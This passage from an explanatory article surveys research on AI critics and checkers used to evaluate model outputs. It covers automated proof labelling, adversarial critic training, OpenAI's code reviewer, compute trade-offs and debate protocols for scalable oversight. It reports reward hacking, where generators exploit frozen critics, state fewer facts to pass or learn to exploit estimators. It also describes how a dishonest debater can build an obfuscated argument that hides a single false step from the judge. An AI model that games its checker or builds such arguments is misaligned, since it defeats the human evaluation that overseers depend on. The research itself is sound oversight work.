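The researchers therefore let the checker analyse each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model assesses that report several times, and the report counts if a majority confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. The researchers send the remaining proofs to an expert or drop them from the training set. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure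 replaced human labels entirely.

The checker in effect learns to find in one attempt what previously took it many. This mostly requires compute, and the flaws are as natural as they can be, but the labels are only as good as the extra checking. If the checker analyses each proof 64 times, it will almost certainly find a flaw that it has a 10% chance of detecting in each analysis. If that chance is only 1%, it will miss the flaw in all 64 analyses 53% of the time. The proof then enters the training set labelled as correct, and the next checker is rewarded for approving it.

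Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts also graded the finished model's competition proofs. The proofs for the problems it had fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and in the others the model had usually identified the real flaw itself. Such stubborn flaws therefore seem to have been rare in competition mathematics, where a problem takes a person hours at most, but this is little reason to expect the same of research-length proofs.

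### Training the critic and the generator against each other

In *RLAC* (2025), the critic looks for one specific thing that is probably wrong with the generator's output, and an external validator checks it. For a short biography, the critic picks a doubtful fact and the validator looks it up in Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test and the validator runs it. The critic gets a point if the output fails the check, and the generator gets one if it passes. For the `/safedir` function, a good critic would propose a test that tries to open `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`.

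The validator checks only the likely errors the critic flags, so labeling requires fewer checks. For eight-sentence biographies, the validator made 77,000 checks during training, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact, and the resulting biographies were slightly more accurate. For code, training took 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

To test whether the critic needed to keep learning, the researchers froze it and trained only the generator. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. A generator that writes fewer bugs would also lower this share, but when the critic kept learning, the share stayed above 39% even though the generator improved more. In the biographies, the generator got past the frozen critic partly by stating fewer facts, including fewer correct ones.

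Training the critic improved the finished code only slightly. The generator solved 93.3% of a standard benchmark with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164. The method also depends on a reliable validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the biographies became less accurate than they were before training. And because the critic learns to propose checks that a program can settle, it gets no practice persuading people of flaws that no program can confirm.

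Several papers also find that a critic goes out of date. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains agents on tasks such as online shopping, a frozen critic sometimes looked strong early on, but a critic trained alongside the agent overtook it as the agent's remaining errors became subtler. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that a generator exploited a frozen discriminator within a few hundred updates, and that training the discriminator better beforehand didn't prevent this. A developer therefore can't build a set of hard examples once and keep using it. This also limits the value of shared collections of annotated errors such as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws*, although these can still serve as a common test.

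*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training the critic on the current generator and training the generator with the new critic. *CineEvolve* (2026), a system that plans videos, refreshes the critic's training set each round with the generator's latest storyboards. A separate teacher model labels the defects, so the critic gets no training signal from defects that the teacher misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, recommends measuring a checker's errors on the generator's own outputs throughout training.

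### Reusing the errors that training leaves behind

A generator produces many wrong solutions while it is learning, and a developer can save them with almost no extra effort. Yang and colleagues, whose checker had learned to mark every solution as wrong, did this for mathematics problems with known solutions. They showed a small model each saved attempt next to the reference solution and asked it to explain what was right or wrong with the attempt without mentioning the reference. They kept an explanation only if its verdict was correct. This produced more than 100,000 critiques without any expert reading them.

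They trained a checker to imitate these critiques, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The second stage used only problems that the generator solved less than 60% of the time. Their larger generator answered 57.3% of the test problems correctly with one sample and 61.8% by majority vote among 16 samples. Weighting the votes by the checker's verdicts raised this to 63.0%.

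A gain of 1.2 points is modest for so much data. The filter checked only the verdict, so some explanations may have given the wrong reason. The errors are natural, but Yang and colleagues didn't select them for being hard to notice, so an ordinary checker probably already catches most of them. Selecting the hard ones would again require a label for every solution that passes the checker, except where a known answer supplies it.

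Training on artificial errors may not be enough even when they closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted about 100,000 wrong steps into a model's training examples for multiplication. In a sample of 100 solutions where the model made its own calculation error, nearly all of the errors had appeared among the artificial ones, yet the model still hadn't learned to correct itself. Correcting one's own work partway through is a different task from criticising a finished solution, but the result suggests that a critic could train on the same errors a generator makes and still fail to notice them.

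## What more compute for the critic buys

If training leaves a critic with only a small chance of noticing a hard flaw, a developer can still run it many times, just as the generator's search tries again until something succeeds.

Let h be the critic's detection rate for the flaw in one particular solution. K independent critiques all miss the flaw with probability (1 − h)^K, so at least one of them names it with probability

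1 − (1 − h)^K.

The hard flaws in the earlier filtering example had h = 0.01. For a 90% chance that at least one critique notices such a flaw, the critic needs about 230 critiques, far more than the 64 checks that DeepSeekMath-V2 ran on each proof. When h is small, the number needed is roughly 2.3/h, so a flaw that is ten times harder to notice takes ten times as many critiques.

A developer can probably afford this. If a critique takes a tenth as many tokens as a solution, 230 critiques cost as much as 23 solutions, which is little compared with a search through a thousand. The human's time is the bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of the critiques raise an objection that is wrong. The human then has 23 false alarms to clear, while on average only 2.3 critiques name the real flaw, so about one objection in eleven is right. If the solution is sound, there are still about 23 objections, and the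 human has to refute all of them before accepting it. (Some will repeat each other, and merging the duplicates saves time.)

A human who sometimes believes false alarms will also reject more sound solutions as the critic raises more false alarms. Someone who believes 5% of them would reject a sound solution 69% of the time after seeing 23.

### Why repeated critiques are seldom independent

Detection rates can differ between flaws even when they average 1%. The critic might name half of the hard flaws 2% of the time and never name the other half. Then 230 critiques would find the flaw in just under half of the solutions, instead of the 90% expected if every flaw had a 1% chance of being named, and no number of critiques would get past half.

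A model's critiques of a solution tend to miss the same things because they come from the same training and respond to the same text. For *DeepCritic*, Yang and colleagues wanted to train a critic that does more than retrace a solution's reasoning, so they collected examples in which a model wrote a second critique that either used a different method or attacked the first one. They kept only examples in which the second critique was right, and in these it corrected a wrong first verdict on 565 of 4,100 flawed steps. Because of that selection, the result shows that a different approach can help but not how often it does. The critic they trained did become more accurate as they sampled more judgments from it.

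Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as

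k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

This formula describes votes, whereas a human with a critic needs only one critique that identifies the flaw. The more relevant result is that all nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But Kohli found about the same lack of independence when the models had to pick the better of two responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a reason not to expect quick improvement. It found that errors are more alike among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A developer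 who picks the most accurate critics may therefore get a less varied set.

### Sorting real objections from false ones

Majority voting, a common way to combine repeated judgments, is useless for rare detections. If one critique in a hundred names the flaw, the solution still passes by 99 votes to 1. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead rejects a proof if any check finds an error. On proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, this rule kept improving the results as the number of checks grew, while majority voting barely changed them.

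The best version of their method reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half and then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of flawed proofs, up from about 66%, but accepted 85% of correct ones, down from 92%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that another run can add objections but never remove any, so some loss of this kind is hard to avoid under such a rule.

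Some of these apparent false alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues read a sample of each model's objections to supposedly correct proofs. Of GPT-5's 20 objections, nine found a critical error that the human graders had missed, nine concerned something minor, and two were nonsense. For a small Qwen model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The human's workload therefore depends heavily on which critic the developer runs so many times.

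A model can also filter out some of the false alarms before a human sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses separate model calls to propose errors and to check them. The proposer reads the whole solution and then parts of it. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The method rejects the solution if enough of the 16 judgments on any one error confirm it.

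This relies on the assumption behind assisted evaluation, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, which the researchers tested on gpt-oss-120b. The model ranked a flawed solution as more suspect than a sound one 68% of the time when judging whole solutions to research-level problems, but ranked a serious objection above a wrong or minor one 90% of the time when judging individual objections. These figures aren't fully comparable, because a proposer that raises many silly objections makes the validator's task easier. But the complete method also did better than voting on whole solutions when both used the same number of tokens.

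The earlier formula gives the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which determines how much reading the critic saves an expert. If that share is one in twelve, the expert reads twelve solutions for each correct one. The table assumes a success rate of 1% and uses Nie and colleagues' results on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with the critic accepting at least 95% of correct solutions.

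| Method | False acceptance rate | Readings per correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on the whole solution | 62% | 65 |
| Proposer and validator | 30% | 32 |
| Proposer and trained validator | 10% | 12 |

More votes on the whole solution soon stopped helping. They gave a more precise estimate of how often the model objects to a solution, but the model still objected to the same solutions. The researchers chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions that they used to measure the results, so a developer facing new problems should expect somewhat worse results. With stronger models, the method also found real mistakes in all eleven OpenAI mathematics preprints they tried it on, though the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

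### OpenAI's code reviewer

When OpenAI put a critic into daily use, it had to decide how many false alarms its programmers would tolerate. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes this critic, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to comment on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The team considered CriticGPT unsuitable for this work. The new critic can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

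The team wants the reviewer to report findings with a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Here C_saved is the cost that fixing the bug avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong comment does. Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth making when

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

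Suppose that checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm does another hour's worth of damage. A bug that would do ten hours' worth of damage is then worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 18% sure of it. For a bug that would do two hours' worth, the reviewer must be at least 67% sure. In the example of 230 critiques, one objection in eleven was right. Under these assumptions, those objections would be worth a person's time only if the flaw would do more than 21 hours' worth of damage. A serious security hole would easily do that much, but most bugs wouldn't.

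An hour per comment is plausible. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned that it was right only after an hour's work. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the reviewer's comments also found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

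The team therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Developers can change this balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only the most critical and certain bugs to as many findings as possible. For the automated checks that OpenAI uses in training, the team prefers to catch as many mistakes as it can, because false alarms matter less there. It advises against using one checker for both purposes, because a generator that over-optimises for passing the checker in training might learn habits, such as writing overly cautious code, that make later review worse.

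#### Cutting the reviewer's budget

The team also tested how well the reviewer works with less compute. They ran GPT-5.1-Codex with different inference budgets on code where an earlier version of the reviewer had reported bugs that people then confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious bugs. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. The team's explanation is that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting one usually takes only a few well-chosen checks.

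The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and that share fell faster on Codex's code as the reviewer's compute budget shrank. Codex's bugs may be subtler, or the reviewer and the generator may overlook the same kinds of mistakes because they are the same model. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who set the budget by testing on human-written code would set it too low for code written by a model.

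This test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found. In the earlier example, the detection rate was 0.3 for 90% of flaws and 0.01 for the other 10%, the hard flaws. Only 0.4% of the flaws that a single critique finds are hard. Sixteen new critiques would find 99% of those known flaws but only 91% of all flaws, and nearly all the ones they missed would be hard. The team acknowledges this limit and adds that the test can't be used to check whether anything new that the reviewer reports with a larger budget is correct.

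#### What happened in use

By October 2025, the reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Across OpenAI's own work, 52.7% of comments lead to a code change, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive.

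The team takes the similar figures for human and model code as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. But the figures cover only the comments the reviewer made. If it missed every subtle bug in Codex's code and reported the obvious ones, authors could still act on 46% of its comments. The figures are also only a rough guide to whether the comments are correct, since an author may ignore a correct comment or change the code just to settle the matter. The team also observes that fewer changes now need a later fix, which is more relevant to missed bugs, but they give no numbers.

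### More solutions or more checks

A developer could also spend the critic's compute on writing more solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal cost. One method samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. The other samples S solutions, has a model check each one V times, and keeps the solution with the best average verdict. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost of the second method is equivalent to writing

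S(1 + λV)

solutions. The researchers allowed their trained checkers twice as many tokens as the generator, so λ was 2, and checking a solution 32 times made it 65 times as expensive.

On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution matched the majority vote using a quarter as many solutions. Earlier studies counted only the solutions and concluded that checking was efficient. When Singhi and colleagues also counted the compute used for the checks, checking needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed 4 times as much compute to match voting and 16 times as much to improve on its best result by 2.5%.

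Checking helped most on hard problems, where it solved up to 30% more than voting did. The right answer to such problems is often too rare to win a vote. Voting also works only when solutions end in short answers that a program can match. Two correct versions of the `/safedir` function will rarely be identical, and a research proposal has no final answer to count. People need critics most for work of this kind, so the comparison is less discouraging for critics than it looks. But it shows that critiques can be long. At λ = 2, 230 critiques of one solution would take as much compute as 460 solutions.

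Sampling more solutions can also make checking easier. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, drew up to 200 solutions to each question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one up to 50 times. On questions with at least one correct solution, the checker's accuracy rose as the pool grew. They had expected it to fall, because a larger pool gives the checker more wrong solutions to mistake for right ones. They attribute the rise to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct solution that argues rigorously enough for the checker to recognise it.

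On one problem from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, so a majority vote would have picked it. Only one solution gave the correct answer, 601. The checker scored that solution at 98%, the best-scoring wrong answer at 76%, and the answer 1 at 36%.

This is compatible with the finding that best-of-N eventually selects convincing errors, because the result depends on whether the correct or the flawed solutions have the more extreme scores, as Yano and colleagues showed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests the correct ones usually did, at least among 200 samples. The evidence is limited, since the AIME test had 15 questions and the researchers ran the search once. On one set of olympiad questions, checking also did slightly worse than voting, which they blame on an unusual question format.

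Their other use of the pool helps a critic more directly. When the best-scoring solutions were nearly tied but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, found where they diverged, and decided which was right at that point. This raised the number of correct answers on 500 problems from 457 to 467. Similarly, a critic that sees the selected `/safedir` function beside a discarded version that uses `commonpath` has a reason to examine the `startswith()` line. The generator has already written the discarded versions, so only the comparison takes extra compute. Comparing them won't help if every version has the same flaw.

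The full procedure checked each of 200 solutions 50 times, at about 13,000 tokens per check. That came to 130 million tokens per question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks cut this to about $200. Using a smaller model for the checks brought it down to $12, and the search still solved seven of the 15 AIME questions, down from eight.

### Longer thinking in each check

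A developer can let the critic think for longer on each check instead of repeating the check. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running any of them. They limited the model's reasoning during training to about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The wrong programs in the training data passed fewer than half of their test cases. In the hardest evaluation, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90%, so they resemble the hard-to-distinguish samples that a critic most needs to recognise.

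The table shows how often models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters picked the correct program in that evaluation. Random guessing would succeed 32% of the time.

| Reasoning limit in training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| 8,000 tokens | 42% | 53% | 62% |
| 16,000 tokens | 41% | 53% | 67% |

The last doubling of compute helped only the largest model, which still chose a wrong program a third of the time. On easier comparisons like those in training, the same model was right 88% of the time. When stronger generators wrote the programs but the errors were just as obvious, its accuracy fell only to 84%. Subtle errors therefore hurt this model's accuracy much more than stronger generators did.

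Sampling several verdicts and taking the most common one gave modest gains to models that had learned to reason at length and almost none to those that hadn't. It never made up for a smaller reasoning limit in training. Extra compute at run time seems to help only after training has taught the model to use it.

In that training, raising the limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the cost of each step for the largest model from about $9 to $37. But a method that trains on a fixed set of saved judgments instead of fresh ones did just as well on the near-correct programs (68%) for $7 a step. These models are small and only choose between programs, so the results may not apply to large critics that have to explain a flaw to a person.

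### How fast the critic's budget has to grow

Singhi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues varied the compute for both writing and checking to find the most accurate final answers. A developer who trains a generator on a checker's verdicts also needs to know how much checking will prevent *reward hacking*, in which the generator earns a high score by exploiting the checker's mistakes instead of doing the task well. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation proposed in 2026 that researchers "study scaling laws of grader compute vs. agent compute", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The grader is the checker and the agent is the generator, and the aim is to find the balance of compute between them that minimises reward hacking.

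Singhi and colleagues found that, for a total budget C, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. As a rough first guess, then, doubling the number of solutions calls for about 1.6 times as many checks of each one, or about 3.2 times as many in total. If that held more generally, checking would take up a growing share of the budget as searches got longer. But the researchers fitted these exponents to a small, old model with at most 128 solutions per problem, and that model hadn't been trained against the checker.

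When the critic reads only the selected solution, the compute it needs depends on how quickly the detection rate h falls as the search gets longer. If a search ten times as long selects flaws half as easy to detect, the critic needs only twice as many critiques. If it selects flaws a tenth as easy to detect, the critic needs ten times as many, so its compute grows as fast as the generator's, and so does the number of false alarms a person has to clear.

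## Flaws that neither model can locate

Running a critic many times helps when each run has some chance of finding the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a case where even a critic as capable as the generator may have nothing specific to report. In this case, which they named the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both models can identify the conclusion of a long argument as false, but neither can locate the step that fails.

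### Physics debates between people

Researchers came across the problem while testing debate with people in place of models. Two debaters argued for different answers to a physics question, and a judge who knew less physics picked the winner. The researchers accepted as judges only people who got all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

In the early debates, the dishonest side could win by dodging questions, or by making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. To prevent this, the researchers required each debater to support an answer with sub-claims, and the debate moved to one disputed sub-claim at a time until the judge could decide it. A debater could also cross-examine an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

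These rules dealt with the evasions, but the dishonest debaters could still build long arguments with a mistake that nobody could find. In one such argument, a debater defended the wrong answer "It speeds up" with two sub-questions, then defended the answers to those with further sub-questions, and so on. At the early branches, the debaters couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require going through every step. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes, so the evidence is mostly the debaters' own experience.

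### Building an argument with one false step

A small example in formal logic shows how a debater can do this without knowing where the mistake is. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

The two steps together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is wrong, but identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. The debater then picks two more uncertain statements, B and C, and uses B to defend the first step and C to defend the second, which gives four steps.

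| Step | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four steps is false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If each statement is a coin toss to both debaters, each step has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of steps and halves that chance. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

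The method for ordinary language is similar. The debater picks a sub-claim that an honest debater might make, and that would probably be true if the answer were right but would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After doing this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. Standard tests quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime, so the opponent knows at least one of these claims is false. But an opponent who could reliably tell which one was false for every choice of X could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool anyone for long, because an honest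 debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign.

### What the judge can learn from spot checks

If the judge checks 50 of the 1,024 steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is about 5%. For a 90% chance, the judge has to check 922 steps, which is hardly less work than checking them all. Random checks work well only when a false conclusion requires many false steps. If a tenth of the steps were false, 22 checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

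An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A judge may start out thinking that an argument is equally likely to be honest, with no false steps, or dishonest, with one. If 50 checks then find nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is honest rises from 50% to just over 51%. The debaters' statements don't help either, because an honest critic of a dishonest argument can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be, and a dishonest critic can say the same about an honest argument.

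The honest physics arguments had this weakness. They ran to 20 or 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. In one of them, the largest disagreement over any step the judge might decide was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. A gap that small matters because, if 30 independent steps were each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

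An honest debater may not be able to stand out by giving the real reason for believing the answer, because an expert's real reason is often a feel for which approach works, gained from solving many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace that feel with a much longer argument from simpler facts, and may not be able to spot an error in that argument quickly.

More compute doesn't help here the way it does when the critic finds a flaw once in a hundred tries. The critic already has all the generator's knowledge, and its best critique of any step is that the step has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Running the critic again produces the same critique of the next step. It can find the flaw only by working through the whole argument, which in the RSA example would take longer than anyone could wait.

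These arguments can arise without anyone designing them. If a developer samples many long arguments and discards every one in which the critic can point to a bad step, the critic can't locate the bad step in any false argument that remains.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) discusses two ways to avoid the problem. In the first, the generator writes out the entire argument in steps a human can judge, the critic points to one bad step, and the human checks only that step. This takes very little human time, but the full argument may be too long to write. In the second, the critic tests whether the generator can answer the kind of sub-question that its argument relies on. For factoring, the critic chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the generator where the product's factors lie. Because the critic knows the answer, it can show when the generator does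 not. But this requires problems that the critic can create together with their solutions, and for some problems based on one-way functions, creating a solved example is as hard as solving a given one.

### A critic that gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. Their *prover* does the generator's job of proposing an answer and defending it. Their *estimator* takes the critic's place, but only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

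1. The prover claims an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim. The estimator's probability for it carries over, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that sub-claim.
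5. After d rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim directly.

In each round, the prover earns

s × (outcome − p) / ρ^k.

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion, and s is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true in a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. In the final round, the human's verdict replaces the draw. The number of rounds left is k, and ρ is a constant, explained below, that makes later rounds count for more. The prover also earns 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start if a draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

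Suppose the prover defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument made of 1,000 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It then states that exactly one sub-claim is false and that all are equally likely to be the false one, which gives each sub-claim a 99.9% probability of being true. These statements are consistent, so the prover earns nothing for spotting a contradiction. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says its probability is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the sub-claim is true and the prover gains 0.001, but in the remaining case the prover loses 0.999. The prover's average gain is zero, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the false sub-claim.

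Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the general case. An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim, and has an argument that meets a condition called stability, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. And for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin.

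A prover that is right 80% of the time therefore gets at most about 80% of the reward it would get if it were always right, so training should favour honest answers.

The second result shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof can't be run because it needs the true answers. The computation the estimator needs also grows as 2^(3q) with the number of sub-claims q, which is a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims. Training has to find a good estimator some other way, with less computation. The estimator must also have all the knowledge the prover has. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, Irving acknowledges that the guarantee would not hold against a stronger prover, which could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

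### What stability demands

Now suppose the 1,000-step argument is honest and every sub-claim is true. A dishonest estimator can respond exactly as before, giving the main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim 99.9%. The prover picks a sub-claim, correctly says its probability is too low, and gains only 0.001. If ρ is 4 and there is one round of splitting, an honest estimator would have lost 1/16, or about 0.06, at the start, so the estimator does better by lying.

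Stability rules out such arguments. Suppose random errors make the answer to each sub-claim wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε and every pattern of errors. In the 1,000-step argument, one randomly placed error makes each answer wrong with probability 0.001 but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ must be at least 1,000.

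Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most published studies support a drug. If 66 of 99 studies support it, overturning the majority takes 17 errors. Spread evenly over the 66 studies, those errors give each study about a 26% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. An estimator that misrepresents the conclusion here must be far off on at least one study, and the prover can earn a reward by picking that study.

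The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

 

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by four of the six authors, presents a simpler protocol with the same limit. The prover states which sub-claims are true. The critic can then win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, it picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

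If the prover lies about the 99 studies and says that 66 support the drug, at least 17 of those 66 statements are false, so a statement picked at random is false at least a quarter of the time. With three levels of such claims, one debate reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/64, and about 150 debates give a 90% chance of catching the lie. Checking every statement would mean judging 99³ of them, or about 970,000. This guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one holds on average.

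### The objection from Barnes

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. The protocol guards against dishonest arguments by rejecting both kinds, so in Barnes's view it doesn't solve the original examples. Its stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step.

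Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Jacob Pfau, another participant, thought the result should still matter to most people who knew of the problem, if they hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only the protocol's ability to accept true answers. This limit on the threat is a gain for safety, because a developer can use the protocol without knowing whether stable arguments exist. But a method that rejects too many correct answers is of little use for training.

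How much this matters depends on the task. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, and Barnes allows that the physics debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. A claim of security is harder to support this way, because a single bad path makes the `/safedir` function insecure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest. This would help where someone can state the claim formally.

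Li and colleagues also prove that the limit applies to other protocols too. If the only way to find out what a human would decide is to ask them, then judging the 1,000-step argument correctly 90% of the time takes at least 800 questions, even when an honest critic helps the judge. Barnes hopes for a protocol that identifies arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was, as mathematicians usually would with a short proof about primes. The bound doesn't rule out such a protocol, because it doesn't account for what the critic might know without asking.

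In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator, and larger models judged the final sub-claims. The training didn't produce truthful reasoning. The provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates stopped being informative.

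Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what a model can learn through training, and argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation. A model this small is weak evidence for that, since it sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on sub-claims, whereas the protocol rewards it only through the debate. The theory applies once the estimator has learned a nearly optimal response to the prover, and their training, which ran for at most 100 rounds, may have been too short.

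## Whether assisted human judgement keeps up as models improve

As models improve, they make fewer errors in their solutions, and the remaining errors are harder to notice. The models also become better critics. The person weighing the critiques stays about as capable as before, so assisted evaluation keeps up only if better critiques improve that person's verdicts enough.

### What to measure

The false acceptance rate f, the obvious measure of whether the checker keeps up, can rise while results improve, because a better generator gives the checker fewer flawed solutions to accept. If the generator's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the share of flawed solutions falls from 50% to 10%, so the checker accepts fewer flawed solutions in total unless f grows at least fivefold.

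For training, f itself matters more. If the developer rewards every accepted solution, a flawed one earns f on average and a correct one earns a, the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts. The incentive to be right is a − f. If a is 90%, this incentive falls from 85 percentage points to 75 as f rises from 5% to 15%, and to 40 if f reaches 50%. If f equalled a, training would no longer favour correct solutions.

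Neither measure shows what the critic contributes. To measure that, researchers have to compare people's judgements of the same solutions with and without critiques, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

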